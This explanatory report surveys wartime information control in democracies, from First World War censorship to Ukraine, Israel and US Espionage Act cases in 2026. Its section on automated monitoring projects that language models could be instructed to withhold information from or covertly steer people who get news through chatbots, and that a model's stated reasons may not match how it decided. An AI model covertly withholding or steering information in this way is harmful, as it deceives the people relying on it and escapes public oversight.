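# AI-enabled information control in democracies under wartime emergency

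## What wartime information control means

Information control is state action that withholds, suppresses, monitors or steers what the public can say and learn. Every government does some of this in peacetime, through secrecy laws and broadcasting rules, and war expands it. An army has good reason to hide the position of its guns, but the same censors can also hide, with less justification, that the government is losing the war. Democracies do this too (the United States has had military censorship since its Civil War), but they claim to do it under published law that courts can review and that lapses when the war ends.

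A wartime emergency is a period of armed conflict in which a government holds legal powers, by declaration or by statute, that it lacks in peacetime. For most of the twentieth century, those powers were limited in practice by how many letters and newspaper proofs a state could pay people to read. Software raises that limit. The evidence is uneven on how far wartime democracies have used such software and whether they can dismantle it afterwards.

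### The four forms

Ukraine, at war with Russia since 2014 and facing a full-scale invasion since February 2022, has used all four forms.

Withholding means that the state does not release information it holds. The amended version of Order No. 73 of the Armed Forces of Ukraine (2022) lists eighteen kinds of information that soldiers and officials must not disclose. They include the results of enemy strikes on military sites and critical infrastructure, which must stay secret until an official body has announced them.

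Suppression means stopping other people from publishing something, or stopping readers from reaching it. In May 2017 Ukraine's president signed a decree that in practice made internet providers block two Russian social networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, along with the email service mail.ru and the search company Yandex. The European Court of Human Rights describes the block in *Boyarov and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), its decision on four users' complaints. Suppression can also take the form of prior review, which requires material to go to a censor before publication. Order 73 imposes prior review on journalists whom commanders admit to the most sensitive "red" zones.

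Watching means reading or recording what people say, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Security Service of Ukraine said that by February 2017 it had counted more than 870 "anti-Ukrainian communities" on the two networks, with about 9.5 million subscribers.

Steering tries to shape what people believe or choose to say without restricting their speech. Several Ukrainian state bodies released an animated video with the motto "One news story – one strike", in which a reporter talks openly in front of a drone factory. The Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian press-freedom group, reported in *General Staff announces "One news story — one strike" video to be revised* that journalists took the video as blaming them for Russian attacks and that the General Staff promised a new version.

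Surveillance can silence people even when no one orders them to be silent. This chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or reading for fear of being watched or punished. Surveillance and withholding information together also build epistemic power, which is the ability to determine what other people know, or to know far more about them than they know about you.

### Where the powers come from

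A government can gain these powers by three legal routes. The most visible is constitutional martial law. Ukraine's president decreed it on 24 February 2022, and parliament approved the decree the same day. The Government of Ukraine's *Revised notification*, sent to the Council of Europe in April 2024, lists the constitutional rights that the decree allows the state to restrict while martial law lasts, including the secrecy of correspondence and the freedom to collect and spread information.

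Such a regime normally carries a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless someone renews it. The Council of Europe's *Notification JJ9325C* (2022) records a term of 30 days in Ukraine's first notice. On 26 October 2026 parliament voted the twenty-first extension, for another 90 days, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Верховная рада в 21-й раз продлила военное положение в Украине* (2026). The number of extensions does not prove entrenchment, the process by which a temporary power becomes hard to remove, because the invasion that justified the first vote continues. It does show that a sunset clause guarantees only a vote every few months, not a particular result.

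Standing statutes exist before the emergency and do not lapse with it. Ukraine's 2017 block, imposed almost five years before martial law, rested on a Law on Sanctions that parliament had passed in August 2014. The block had a three-year term, but the authorities extended it and it remains in force. Israel's military censor likewise works under regulations older than the state. Because a standing statute looks like normal law, it can attract less scrutiny than a declared emergency. When 49 Ukrainian members of parliament challenged the block, the Constitutional Court declined in 2018 to hear them, saying they had cited constitutional articles without basing an argument on them.

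The last route is more aggressive use of ordinary law. The Security Service opened 30 criminal proceedings in 2016 against owners and administrators of groups on the Russian networks, and more than 400 in 2022 against people who used those networks for what it called illegal information activities. The two counts do not cover quite the same people, and a full-scale invasion produces more real collaborators as well as more zealous prosecutors, so the rise cannot be attributed to zeal alone.

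Decrees, statutes and notices show what a government may do. They are poor evidence of how often officials did it, or to whom.

### Derogation

Human-rights treaties allow limits on speech even when there is no emergency. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits restrictions that are prescribed by law, serve a listed aim such as national security, and are necessary in a democratic society. During an emergency, a state can go further by derogating, which means giving formal notice that it is suspending some treaty rights.

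Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights governs derogation, the suspension of some Convention obligations in an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), which the Court's Registry wrote and which does not bind the judges, divides the article's main test into three conditions. There must be a war or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation; the measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires; and they must not conflict with the state's other duties under international law. States may derogate from the rights to free speech and privacy, but not from the bans on torture, slavery and punishment without law, or from the right to life except for deaths in lawful acts of war. The state must also tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what measures it has taken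 and why, and when they end.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United Nations counterpart, has similar wording but adds that the state must officially proclaim the emergency and must not discriminate solely on the basis of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The two systems differ more on how long an emergency may last. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) treats derogation as temporary and makes a return to normality the state's overriding aim. The Strasbourg court has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and it accepted that one in Northern Ireland could last many years.

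A valid derogation does not settle a case. The European Court of Human Rights first asks whether the measure is permitted under the ordinary article, and considers the derogation only if it is not. It then gives the government a "wide margin of appreciation", mostly deferring to its view of the danger. The margin has limits. The former European Commission of Human Rights found no genuine emergency behind the Greek military government's derogation after the 1967 coup, and the Court rejected Armenia's attempt to treat post-election demonstrations in Yerevan as a threat to the life of the nation. Neither government was fighting a war at the time. A state under invasion will easily show that the life of the nation is threatened, so any real dispute will be over whether the situation strictly requires its measures.

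Ukraine has changed the scope of its derogations during the war. Its April 2024 notice kept the derogations from the Convention's articles on privacy, expression and assembly, but withdrew those from several others, including Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. An updated notice in January 2025 listed Article 13 again, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (2026). Such notices are useful for establishing dates but contain little about a state's conduct. The Human Rights Committee wants full information on the measures and a clear explanation of the reasons for them. The one-page enclosure in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2026), a notice from May 2026, gives the decree, the approving law and the new dates, but describes no individual measure.

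### Proportionality, applied to a filming ban

Proportionality is the legal test that a restriction must serve a real aim and go no further than that aim requires. Suppose a government at war bans everyone from filming missile impact sites or publishing footage of them.

The rule needs a legal basis that people can find and understand beforehand. A published rule that names the sites and the penalty would probably be enough, but a looser one might not. The International Press Institute's *Military authorities in Kriviy Rih ban journalists from filming site* (2024) describes how, in June 2024, a regional press officer told journalists in a group chat that "relevant structures" had banned filming at a strike site in the city of Kryvyi Rih. People cannot look up a ban with no named author, or easily appeal against it.

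Article 10 lists national security among the legitimate aims for restricting expression. Natalia Humeniuk, the Ukrainian military's spokeswoman in the south, said that footage posted during raids helps Russian forces adjust their fire, as reported in Media Center Ukraine's *Photos and videos from the sites of attacks on civilian targets* (2023). Footage may also endanger rescuers. The Institute of Mass Information reported that Russian forces in Kherson repeatedly shelled places already burning from earlier strikes in order to kill the rescuers. Officials sometimes also argue, as air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told the Kyiv Independent, that film of an air-defence launch lets the enemy locate the launcher. That argument supports a ban on filming launches but does very little to justify a ban on filming impacts.

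The next part of the test is whether a milder measure would work, and the total ban is hard to defend on this point. Ukraine's ministries agreed with journalists that reporters could gather material at once and publish it after 12 hours for military sites and three hours for civilian ones, according to Ukrinform's *Journalists allowed to show military sites struck by enemy with 12-hour delay*. If the aim is to stop gunners from using reports to correct their aim while they are still firing, a delay achieves it. The government's best reply is that information about some damage stays useful for much longer. An enemy planner who cannot tell whether a substation is out of action would still want a photograph of it a week later. That argument applies to barracks and power plants, but hardly to blocks of flats.

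The military gain has to be weighed against the information the public loses. Footage of impacts is one way people learn whether their air defences work and whether the enemy is hitting civilians. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes in its summary of a Strasbourg ruling against Russia that restrictions on debate about a war call for the closest scrutiny. The European Information Society Institute, an advocacy group, argues in its *Third-Party Intervention* (2024), filed in the Boyarov case, that an emergency may excuse a government from asking a judge first, but that even a formal derogation cannot excuse having no independent review at all.

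If the ban fails under Article 10, the government can rely on its derogation. The judges would then consider, among other things, whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether officials kept the need for the ban under review, and whether the emergency had since eased, which would lead them to apply the test more strictly. A delay of a few hours should pass without any derogation, and an indefinite ban on showing civilian damage would probably fail even with one, but a ban on showing damage to power stations is harder to judge.

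That forecast may overestimate the Court's willingness to intervene. In March 2026 it declared the Boyarov complaints inadmissible, partly because it found them manifestly ill-founded. The government had told the Court that the material behind the original proposal to block the networks no longer existed, because of the risk that invading troops would seize it. The government had instead supplied a later summary by the security service.

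### Three generations of automated monitoring

Automated monitoring uses software to read or score communications without a person looking at each one. It has developed over three generations, and the older ones are still in use.

The simplest method is a keyword list. An official writes down words or names, and a program picks out every message that contains one. The method is cheap, and anyone can inspect the list, but it does not account for context. If the list includes "launcher", the program picks out a soldier's leak, a toy advertisement and a news report, but misses a leaker who writes "the big pipe" instead.

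A classifier is a program that scores how likely each item is to belong to a category, such as incitement. People first label thousands of examples, and the program adjusts itself until its scores match their labels. Someone then sets a threshold, the score above which an item triggers an action such as deletion or review by an analyst. A lower threshold catches more of what the state is looking for but also produces more false positives, items flagged by mistake. When the category is rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags. The labels reflect the judgement of the people who made them, and each new category or language usually needs new labels.

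A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is trained on text and can read, classify and write language. An official can describe a category in a sentence ("posts that reveal where a missile landed") and change it the same afternoon without labelling new examples. The model can take account of context and slang, work in several languages, summarise a thousand posts, and give a reason for flagging one, though that reason may not reflect how it reached its answer. If people get their news from a chatbot, it can also be instructed to withhold information or steer them, with no blacked-out newspaper column to show that something is missing. This last use is a projection for wartime democracies.

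Each generation changes the scale of control, meaning how much the state reads and the cost per item. As an invented example, suppose a country's people send ten million public messages a day and a reader needs thirty seconds for each. Reading them all takes about 10,400 people on eight-hour shifts. If software flags one message in a hundred, about 104 people can check the flags. The daily cost is N × (m + f × h), where N is the number of messages, m the machine's cost for each, f the share it flags and h the human cost of checking one flag. A language model has a higher m than a keyword list. It can still lower the total cost if it reduces f enough, or if the state lets it check the flags too, which removes h but leaves no person reviewing the messages.

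Ukraine's legal documents reveal little about which generation of information control is in use. Order 73 requires army units to monitor what Ukrainian and foreign journalists publish about the defence forces, and the Security Service reported more than 860 incidents of "destructive content" on the two Russian networks between 2017 and 2019. Neither text mentions software, and a small team could have logged that many incidents by hand.

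### Four things to undo

Reversibility is how fully a state can undo its emergency controls once the emergency is over. It has four parts, and success in one is little evidence of success in the others.

The law is the easiest to check. Order 73 loses force by its own terms when martial law ends, but the 2017 block does not, because it depends on the sanctions statute. Moldova is a clear example of a legal ending. Its state of emergency ended on 30 December 2023, and the following April it notified the Council of Europe that its derogations were over. The European Information Society Institute claims that temporary blocks frequently become permanent, but its brief supports this with a handful of cases chosen by an advocate.

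The organisation is the staff, budgets, contracts and working relationships with telecom firms and platforms that developed around the power. A government can repeal a law in a day and still keep the office for decades under another name.

The data are the stored messages, files and lists of suspects, and every copy sent to another agency or an ally. Deleting them protects the people in the files, but it can also destroy the evidence those people or a court would need to judge what the state did, as the fate of the Ukrainian sanctions material shows.

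Software is the least familiar of the four. Deleting intercepted messages does not remove what a classifier learned from them, so fully undoing the system also requires deleting or retraining the classifier. With a general-purpose language model there may be almost nothing to dismantle, because the same model is on sale to everyone and the censor added only a paragraph of instructions. The state would have to cut the model's connection to people's communications. This too is a projection, since no democracy has yet had to dismantle such a system after a war.

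### Which cases count

This report covers electoral democracies at war, from Britain and the United States in the two world wars to Israel, Ukraine and the United States now. It includes Ukraine even though the country's martial-law decree also allows limits on the right to vote. It also covers a few emergencies outside conventional war, chiefly American and French counter-terrorism programmes, because they left the best records of automated monitoring. Governments in such emergencies can claim information powers much like wartime ones. When Moldova declared a 60-day emergency over energy supplies in March 2026, its notice of derogation included coordinating the mass media and special rules for telecommunications.

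The record of wartime censorship by people is long, and detailed where archives have opened, but the record of AI in that role is short. Most claims about what language models would do for a wartime censor are extrapolated from capability tests, commercial moderation, or surveillance that began for other reasons, so this report treats them as projections.

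## Britain and the United States in the two world wars

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 and passed the Espionage Act on 15 June. The Act punished people who obtained or passed on secrets about the national defence. It also set prison terms of up to 20 years for anyone who, in wartime, spread false statements to hinder the armed forces, tried to cause insubordination among soldiers or obstructed recruiting. President Woodrow Wilson had wanted the power to punish newspapers for printing defence information he had declared off limits, but Congress struck that clause from the bill.

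In May 1918 Congress extended the Espionage Act's restrictions on speech to cover opinions. The amendment, known as the Sedition Act, banned "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the flag or military uniforms. Federal prosecutors brought roughly 2,000 cases under the two laws and won about 1,000 convictions.

Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia, had printed some 15,000 leaflets telling drafted men that conscription was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction in March 1919. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government may punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of harms Congress has the power to prevent, and that some speech tolerated in peacetime may be punished in wartime. A week later the Court upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, who had run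 for president four times, over a speech in Canton, Ohio. Debs ran again from prison in 1920 and won more than 900,000 votes.

Jacob Abrams and his friends had scattered leaflets in New York against sending American troops to Russia, and some of them were sentenced to 20 years in prison. In November 1919 the Court upheld those sentences too, but this time Holmes dissented, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis. Holmes saw no immediate danger in the leaflets. His view largely prevailed in 1969, when *Brandenburg v. Ohio* limited punishment to speech that is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

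All these rulings came after the armistice of November 1918, so the Supreme Court's review did not help the defendants during the war. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in December 1920 or March 1921 (reference works differ), which restored the 1917 wording. President Harding freed Debs at Christmas 1921, and President Coolidge released the last prisoners two years later.

### The Post Office and the Committee on Public Information

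Trials were slow, and juries sometimes acquitted. The Post Office could act faster because the Espionage Act also made any publication that violated it unmailable and left the initial decision to Postmaster General Albert Burleson. Within about a year, roughly 75 papers had lost their mailing privileges or kept them by promising to print nothing more about the war.

In the summer of 1917 the New York postmaster refused to carry the August issue of *The Masses*, a socialist monthly. Judge Learned Hand ordered him to take it, but an appeals judge suspended the order. The Post Office then withdrew the magazine's cheap second-class rate, arguing that it was no longer a regular periodical because it had missed an issue in the mails. The *Milwaukee Leader*, a socialist daily, lost the same rate in 1917 and got it back only in 1921, after the Supreme Court had sided with the Post Office. A law of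 October 1917 required foreign-language papers to file translations of their war news with the local postmaster unless they held a permit, which was close to prior review.

President Wilson created the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, under the journalist George Creel, to steer public opinion about the war. It recruited about 75,000 volunteers, the Four Minute Men, to give short patriotic talks in cinemas. It also asked editors to leave certain military subjects out of their papers, though no law required them to comply. The government closed the committee in 1919.

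The army read its soldiers' letters home. Its *base censor report* describes an office that moved from Saint-Nazaire to Paris and whose workload rose from December 1917 to a peak in November 1918, when the fighting stopped. By the early 1940s the United States had largely dismantled its wartime intelligence operations because people thought such practices improper, according to Censored and Military Postal History's *Gentlemen Do Not Read Each Other's Mail*.

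### Britain's regulations and notices

Britain passed its Defence of the Realm Act on 8 August 1914, four days after declaring war. This very short law let the government make regulations, and ministers kept adding to them. Regulation 27 punished false reports and statements likely to cause disaffection or harm recruiting. The authorities could also seize presses, and in November 1915 they seized that of *The Globe*, a London evening paper that had wrongly insisted that the war minister, Lord Kitchener, had resigned. Early in 1916 they stopped the Glasgow socialist paper *Forward* for several weeks after it described the hostile reception that munitions workers had given the minister David Lloyd George. From November 1917 anyone printing a leaflet about the war or the peace had to send it first to the Press Bureau, the government's censorship office.

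The D-Notice system began in 1912, two years before the First World War. Officials and newspaper proprietors set up a joint committee through which the Admiralty and War Office could ask editors, in confidence, not to print particular information. The notices had no legal force, but editors had reasons to comply, since they risked prosecution under the Official Secrets Act of 1911 and ministries told cooperative editors more.

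Most of the Defence of the Realm regulations, including the powers over the press, lapsed in 1921, when Britain declared the war legally over. By then Parliament had passed the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which let governments proclaim an emergency in peacetime and rule by regulation in much the same way.

### How American censors read the mail in 1941–45

Within an hour of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the United States was censoring telegraph, cable and telephone traffic with Hawaii, according to *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972), a thesis on the wartime Office of Censorship. The navy had been drafting censorship plans since 1939 and the army had trained a few officers that summer, so a censorship organisation that had largely disappeared after the First World War was restored within days.

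The First War Powers Act of 18 December gave the president power to censor any communication crossing the country's borders. The next day Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship and gave its director "absolute discretion" over that traffic. He appointed Byron Price, a senior editor at the Associated Press, who believed that only people who disliked censorship should be allowed to practise it. Price told McDaniel in 1971 that compulsory censorship of border traffic had made up 99 per cent of the office's work.

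People sending a cable had to give the cable company the full names and addresses of both sender and recipient. A censor in the company's operating room read each cable before transmission and could pass, delay, paraphrase, suppress or cancel it, delete part of it, return it for correction, or refer it to the chief cable censor. Cables could not mention ships' movements or use private codes, although businesses could use nine approved commercial codes if they marked the message accordingly. Censors also listened live to international telephone calls and could cut the line. At first, callers could speak only English, French, Spanish or Portuguese.

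Mail took far more labour. Clerks compared the names and addresses on envelopes with a watch list of 75,000 to 100,000 people, and examiners opened any letter that matched. They also looked for familiar handwriting under a new name. An examiner could cut out a passage with a razor blade or hold the letter back. If the paper looked treated, the letter went to a technical division that tested for secret ink. The office copied useful passages as "intercepts" and sent them to the agency concerned, such as the State Department, the army or the FBI.

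The US Office of Censorship employed 14,462 people at its peak in February 1943. McDaniel, drawing on Price's official report, writes that more than 10,000 of them worked on the mail, handling over a million letters a day. Each week the office also monitored some 350,000 overseas cables and telegrams and 25,000 telephone calls. Most of the censors were women, many of them former teachers or bank staff. They trained for little more than a week, and together they read over a hundred languages.

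A million letters a day among 10,000 people is about 100 each, or one every five minutes of an eight-hour day. At that pace, a country sending ten million messages a day would need 100,000 censors. This pace understates how many modern messages the censors could have handled, because letters are longer than most modern messages and some of the staff sorted or supervised. But the censors also did not open every letter.

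The censors did catch spies. Letters sent from New York to Spain and Portugal contained messages in secret ink, and the FBI matched the handwriting to a baggage declaration by Ernest Lehmitz, who kept a boarding house on Staten Island. He was sentenced to 30 years in prison. Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer, wrote to Buenos Aires about broken dolls that apparently stood for damaged warships. She was sentenced to ten years for evading censorship, a charge that did not require prosecutors to prove she had reached the enemy.

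Much of this effort went to false positives. American boys used fruit juice and vinegar as invisible ink for club messages, and because examiners could not tell their letters from a spy's, FBI agents ended up explaining the law to parents. In early 1942 censors clipped articles from copies of the *Los Angeles Times* bound for Mexico but let Texas papers through uncut, though these probably carried the same syndicated articles.

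Intercepts could also be misused inside the government. After Price found stacks of them in unlocked storerooms at the State Department, he refused blanket requests from the army and the FBI and made agencies justify each request. Censors were to report only material with a direct bearing on the war, according to passages of his final report quoted in the flyingpenguin blog post *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war*.

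Those limits did not protect Vivien Kellems, a Connecticut manufacturer who announced in January 1944 that she would not pay part of her income tax. Soon afterwards the columnist Drew Pearson broadcast lines from her letters to a German living in Argentina, and Congressman John Coffee read her endearments on the House floor. Only a censorship intercept could have supplied them. Price testified that the German had corresponded with several people in the United States. Kellems was the only one of them who had publicly attacked the administration, and only her letters became public. A Senate committee never found the leaker. The State Department had passed the intercepts to two other agencies, and both said they had destroyed their copies.

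McDaniel's other political case is weaker. Censors delayed articles that Wendell Willkie, Roosevelt's Republican opponent in 1940, had written for a London newspaper, while a speech by the vice-president went to England without delay. Roosevelt had sent Price to tell Willkie that he must submit to censorship at the border like everyone else, as the law required. The articles eventually left the country.

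### The voluntary press code

Price had no legal power to demand copy in advance from domestic newspapers and radio stations, and he did not want it. He had to persuade more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weekly or semi-weekly papers and 925 radio stations to cooperate. He did have a threat in reserve, at least against broadcasters, because the attorney general had advised him early in 1942 that his authority over them was almost unlimited.

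In January 1942 the office issued the Code of Wartime Practices, five pages for the press and seven for broadcasters. It listed subjects to leave out unless a qualified official had released them. EBSCO's *U.S. Office of Censorship* says these included troop, ship and plane movements, fortifications, weather, casualty lists and bomb damage. Editors checked doubtful stories against the code, then dropped the detail, asked the government department concerned, or called the office's 24-hour line. If a paper broke the code, the office complained. Even Eleanor Roosevelt received a stern letter after she described the weather on her travels in her newspaper column.

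About half of all violations involved weather. Under the weather rule, Memphis stations could not discuss the tornadoes that killed hundreds of people in March 1942, and the office then changed the code to permit emergency bulletins that it had approved. In late 1944 Japanese balloon bombs began landing in the western states, and Price asked editors not to report them. Editors stayed silent even after one bomb killed six people in Oregon in May 1945. Their silence kept reports of the results from Japan, but it also delayed a warning to people in the areas where the bombs were landing.

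To hide the atomic bomb, the US Office of Censorship asked editors to avoid a list of phrases and elements. Only uranium mattered, and the other elements, including polonium, thorium and hafnium, were listed to disguise its importance. The press largely obeyed the office's code, despite failures such as a *Chicago Tribune* story about the battle of Midway in 1942 and a congressman's remark about Japanese depth charges in 1943.

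The American press also followed the wartime censorship code on matters with little military value. The code covered the president's movements, and Byron Price, the director of censorship, answered only to the president, so Roosevelt in effect censored the news about himself. Tens of thousands of people saw him on a two-week tour of war factories in September 1942, but newspapers reported almost nothing about it until it was over. He used the same rule to keep weekends at home out of the news, and possibly to keep his failing health out of the 1944 election. Price wrote privately that Roosevelt had "greatly abused" the arrangement.

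### The *Daily Worker*, 1941–42

In the Second World War, Britain also relied mainly on editors, who submitted doubtful stories to censors at the Ministry of Information because clearance protected them from prosecution. As a backstop, Regulation 2D of 1940 let the Home Secretary ban a newspaper without a court's prior approval if he was satisfied that it was systematically publishing matter "calculated to foment opposition" to the successful prosecution of the war.

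On 21 January 1941 Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, used Defence Regulation 2D to ban the *Daily Worker*, the Communist Party's paper, and *The Week*, the Communist journalist Claud Cockburn's newsletter. The party had opposed the war since the autumn of 1939, when the Soviet Union had a pact with Germany. The House of Commons backed Morrison by 297 votes to 11.

Five months later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the party immediately came out in support of the war. This removed the reason for the ban, but Morrison kept it until August 1942, fourteen months after the invasion. In March 1942 he also threatened to use the same regulation against the *Daily Mirror*, which did not oppose the war, over a cartoon of a torpedoed sailor on a raft, captioned with a rise in the price of petrol. He never carried out the threat. Regulation 2D closed two publications in all, which makes it a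 narrow power by the standards of 1917, but the long delay in lifting the ban is more worrying than the number of closures.

### What ended and what stayed

| Power or body | Began | Ended | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Notice system (UK) | 1912 | Still operating | The committee, under a new name since 2015 |
| Defence of the Realm Act (UK) | August 1914 | Mostly lapsed in 1921 | Its method, in the Emergency Powers Act 1920 |
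| Committee on Public Information (US) | April 1917 | 1919 | No office; the press code of 1942 resembled its requests to editors |
| Espionage Act (US) | June 1917 | Still in force | Both the secrets provisions and the wartime speech provisions |
| Sedition Act (US) | May 1918 | Repealed in the winter of 1920–21 | Prisoners, until December 1923 |
| Regulation 2D (UK) | 1940 | Gone by 1946 | Nothing |
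| Office of Censorship (US) | December 1941 | November 1945 | Sealed records and a director on call |

Price hung an "out of business" sign on his door at the Office of Censorship the day after Japan surrendered, and the office formally closed on 15 November 1945, according to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*. In his final report he warned the government that censors must never have power over editorial opinion, as a news agency reported that December under the headline *Must Be Limited*. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Price reluctantly agreed to run censorship again if war broke out with the Soviet Union, according to *Byron Price*, a page published by his college fraternity, Phi Delta Theta.

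The D-Notice committee now issues Defence and Security Media Advisory notices. These are openly published standing requests on subjects such as military plans, weapons and the identities of intelligence staff, and editors may still ignore them. The system costs little and bans nothing, which may be why no government has felt pressed to abolish it.

The bodies that ended were either expensive, like the office that paid 14,462 staff, or tied by law to the war. A permanent statute like the Espionage Act costs nothing to leave in force. Seven cases from two countries cannot prove that these differences explain which measures lasted, and they give only mixed support to the theory that each crisis ratchets state power upwards.

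### What the files leave out

Archives preserve dates, orders, staff numbers and names well, which is how historians know that Morrison signed the *Daily Worker* order and how many people Price employed. Even these records have large gaps. The Office of Censorship left more than 500 cubic feet of records, but according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, its intelligence and security files, apart from one division's unpublished history, are sealed and can be opened only with the president's permission. Much of McDaniel's account therefore relies on the office's own report and on letters from Price, who had good reason to view the office favorably. The official claim that no merchant ship was reported lost through intercepted communications has the same weakness, and McDaniel noted its cautious wording.

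Archives do not record the stories that reporters never wrote. If a reporter in 1943 decided that a factory accident was not worth a telephone call to the censor, the decision left no document. The absence of a story therefore does not show whether the reporter complied willingly or was intimidated. Archives also hold little evidence of people who wrote duller letters because a censor would read them.

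### The Espionage Act since 1945

The Act's wartime speech section is still law, though the Supreme Court's later rulings would make it hard to use against someone like Schenck today. The government has made more use of the Act's provisions on secrets. Congress widened them in 1950, during the Korean War, to punish anyone who holds defence information without authority and passes it on or keeps it. Read literally, that covers reporters as well as leakers. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but it left open whether the government could prosecute them afterwards, as The Nation (2024) pointed out. The government did charge Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, but lost the case because of its own misconduct.

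For decades such prosecutions were rare. The Obama and Trump administrations charged more whistleblowers under the Act than all earlier administrations combined, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *espionage act*, a collection of court papers. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in June 2024. He was the first person convicted under the Act for receiving classified documents from a source and publishing them, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lawsuit seeks transparency on Assange prosecution*. He was sentenced to 62 months, according to the free-speech group FIRE. Because he pleaded guilty, no American appeals court ruled on whether such a conviction is constitutional. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who leaked documents on Israel's plans to strike Iran, was sentenced to 37 months, according to The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst Sentenced To Prison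 For Releasing Documents*.

In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her devices. Prosecutors then charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor, with five counts of passing on classified defence information and one of keeping it, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case* (2026). The affidavit behind the search, *In re Washington Post search unsealing Redacted warrant affidavit* (2026), names Natanson as the person who received the material. The government did not need to accuse her of a crime to get the warrant, because a search warrant can cover anyone who holds evidence.

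Prosecutors then subpoenaed Ellen Nakashima of the *Post*, who had covered the war with Iran, and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to testify before a grand jury. They later withdrew the subpoenas without explanation, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026). Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said reporters "are not our targets" but the people entrusted with secrets were. In July the Justice Department said it would also withdraw subpoenas for *New York Times* reporters' call and text records, according to *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications* (Deese, 2026).

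In October prosecutors charged James Comey, the former FBI director, with two counts over a leak to the *Times* on 5 October 2016. They filed on the leak's tenth anniversary, after two earlier investigations had ended without charges, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*. The 1950 law allows ten years for an indictment, but the Justice Department had filed only a "criminal information", a charge that no grand jury has approved. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that this means the case must fail. Deese (2026), in *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid*, reported that prosecutors had raised possible later conduct that could allow the case to continue, and that the judge put hard questions to Comey's lawyers. The press had reported no ruling by early December.

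The most recent arrest, on 23 October, was of Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor accused of giving intelligence reports to a journalist who writes a Substack newsletter. *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (Trotta, 2026) identifies her as his girlfriend. Prosecutors allege that he went well outside his duties to get the reports. Her articles concerned Israel's relationship with American military and intelligence agencies, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Espionage Act* calls a matter of clear public interest. A judge released him before trial over the government's objection, which *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026) describes as rare in such cases.

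None of the 2026 charges is against a journalist. On 6 December, Karem, Zaid and Higdon (2026) were still asking in *The DOJ is Gunning for Reporters* how long it would be before the Justice Department tried to jail one. The wording of the 1950 amendment would allow such a prosecution, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment would bar it.

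## Censorship in present wars: Israel, Ukraine and the United States

In Israel, an army officer can block a story before publication. In Ukraine, military orders ban reporting on some subjects and delay it on others. The United States had no censorship law when it went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and prosecutors can use the Espionage Act only after a secret has been disclosed. US officials have instead put pressure on the news media through broadcasting licences and building passes.

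### How Israel's military censor works

Israel's military censor is a unit of the army's Intelligence Corps, and Netanel Kula has headed it since April 2025. Its powers come from regulations that the British administration of Palestine issued in 1945 and Israel kept after independence.

Anyone who reports from inside Israel, or for an Israeli publication, must submit articles on "security issues" to the military censor before publishing them. Editors decide which articles those are. The censor's list of sub-topics fills six pages and includes intelligence agencies, arms deals and people held without trial, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade*. +972 is an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that must submit its own copy to the censor and regards the institution as illiberal. The censor can approve an article, demand cuts or ban it.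 During emergencies, its staff also sit in television studios to monitor live broadcasts. It can act after publication too, as it did in 2025 against a column in the daily *Haaretz* that described where Iranian missiles had landed in Tel Aviv.

Israeli outlets are not allowed to tell their audience that the censor has intervened in a story, so readers have to guess. In some earlier wars, newspapers left a blank space where text had been cut, which showed readers that something was missing. In August 2025 the news site Walla reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office in the Tel Aviv military headquarters was unusable and needed renovation, but did not say why. *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, cites the report as a probable example of censorship, since it came soon after a war in which Iran had fired missiles at the city.

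In 1989, in a case about a newspaper's criticism of the head of the Mossad, Israel's High Court ruled that the censor may intervene only if there is a "near certainty" that publication will do real damage to state security. The test is demanding in principle, but the censor applies it alone and in private, and editors on deadline rarely go to court over a deleted paragraph.

The regulations also allow fines, suspensions, closures and prosecutions, though +972 knew of no recent case in which the censor had used them. The system relies on cooperation, and it treats those who don't cooperate unequally. Channel 14, an ultranationalist station, repeatedly aired battle plans and intelligence methods in 2025. Security officials thought this did real damage, but nobody punished the station. That year Kula's predecessor, Kobi Mandelblit, asked the Attorney General to investigate journalists who had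 allegedly passed restricted information to foreign outlets, and the Attorney General refused.

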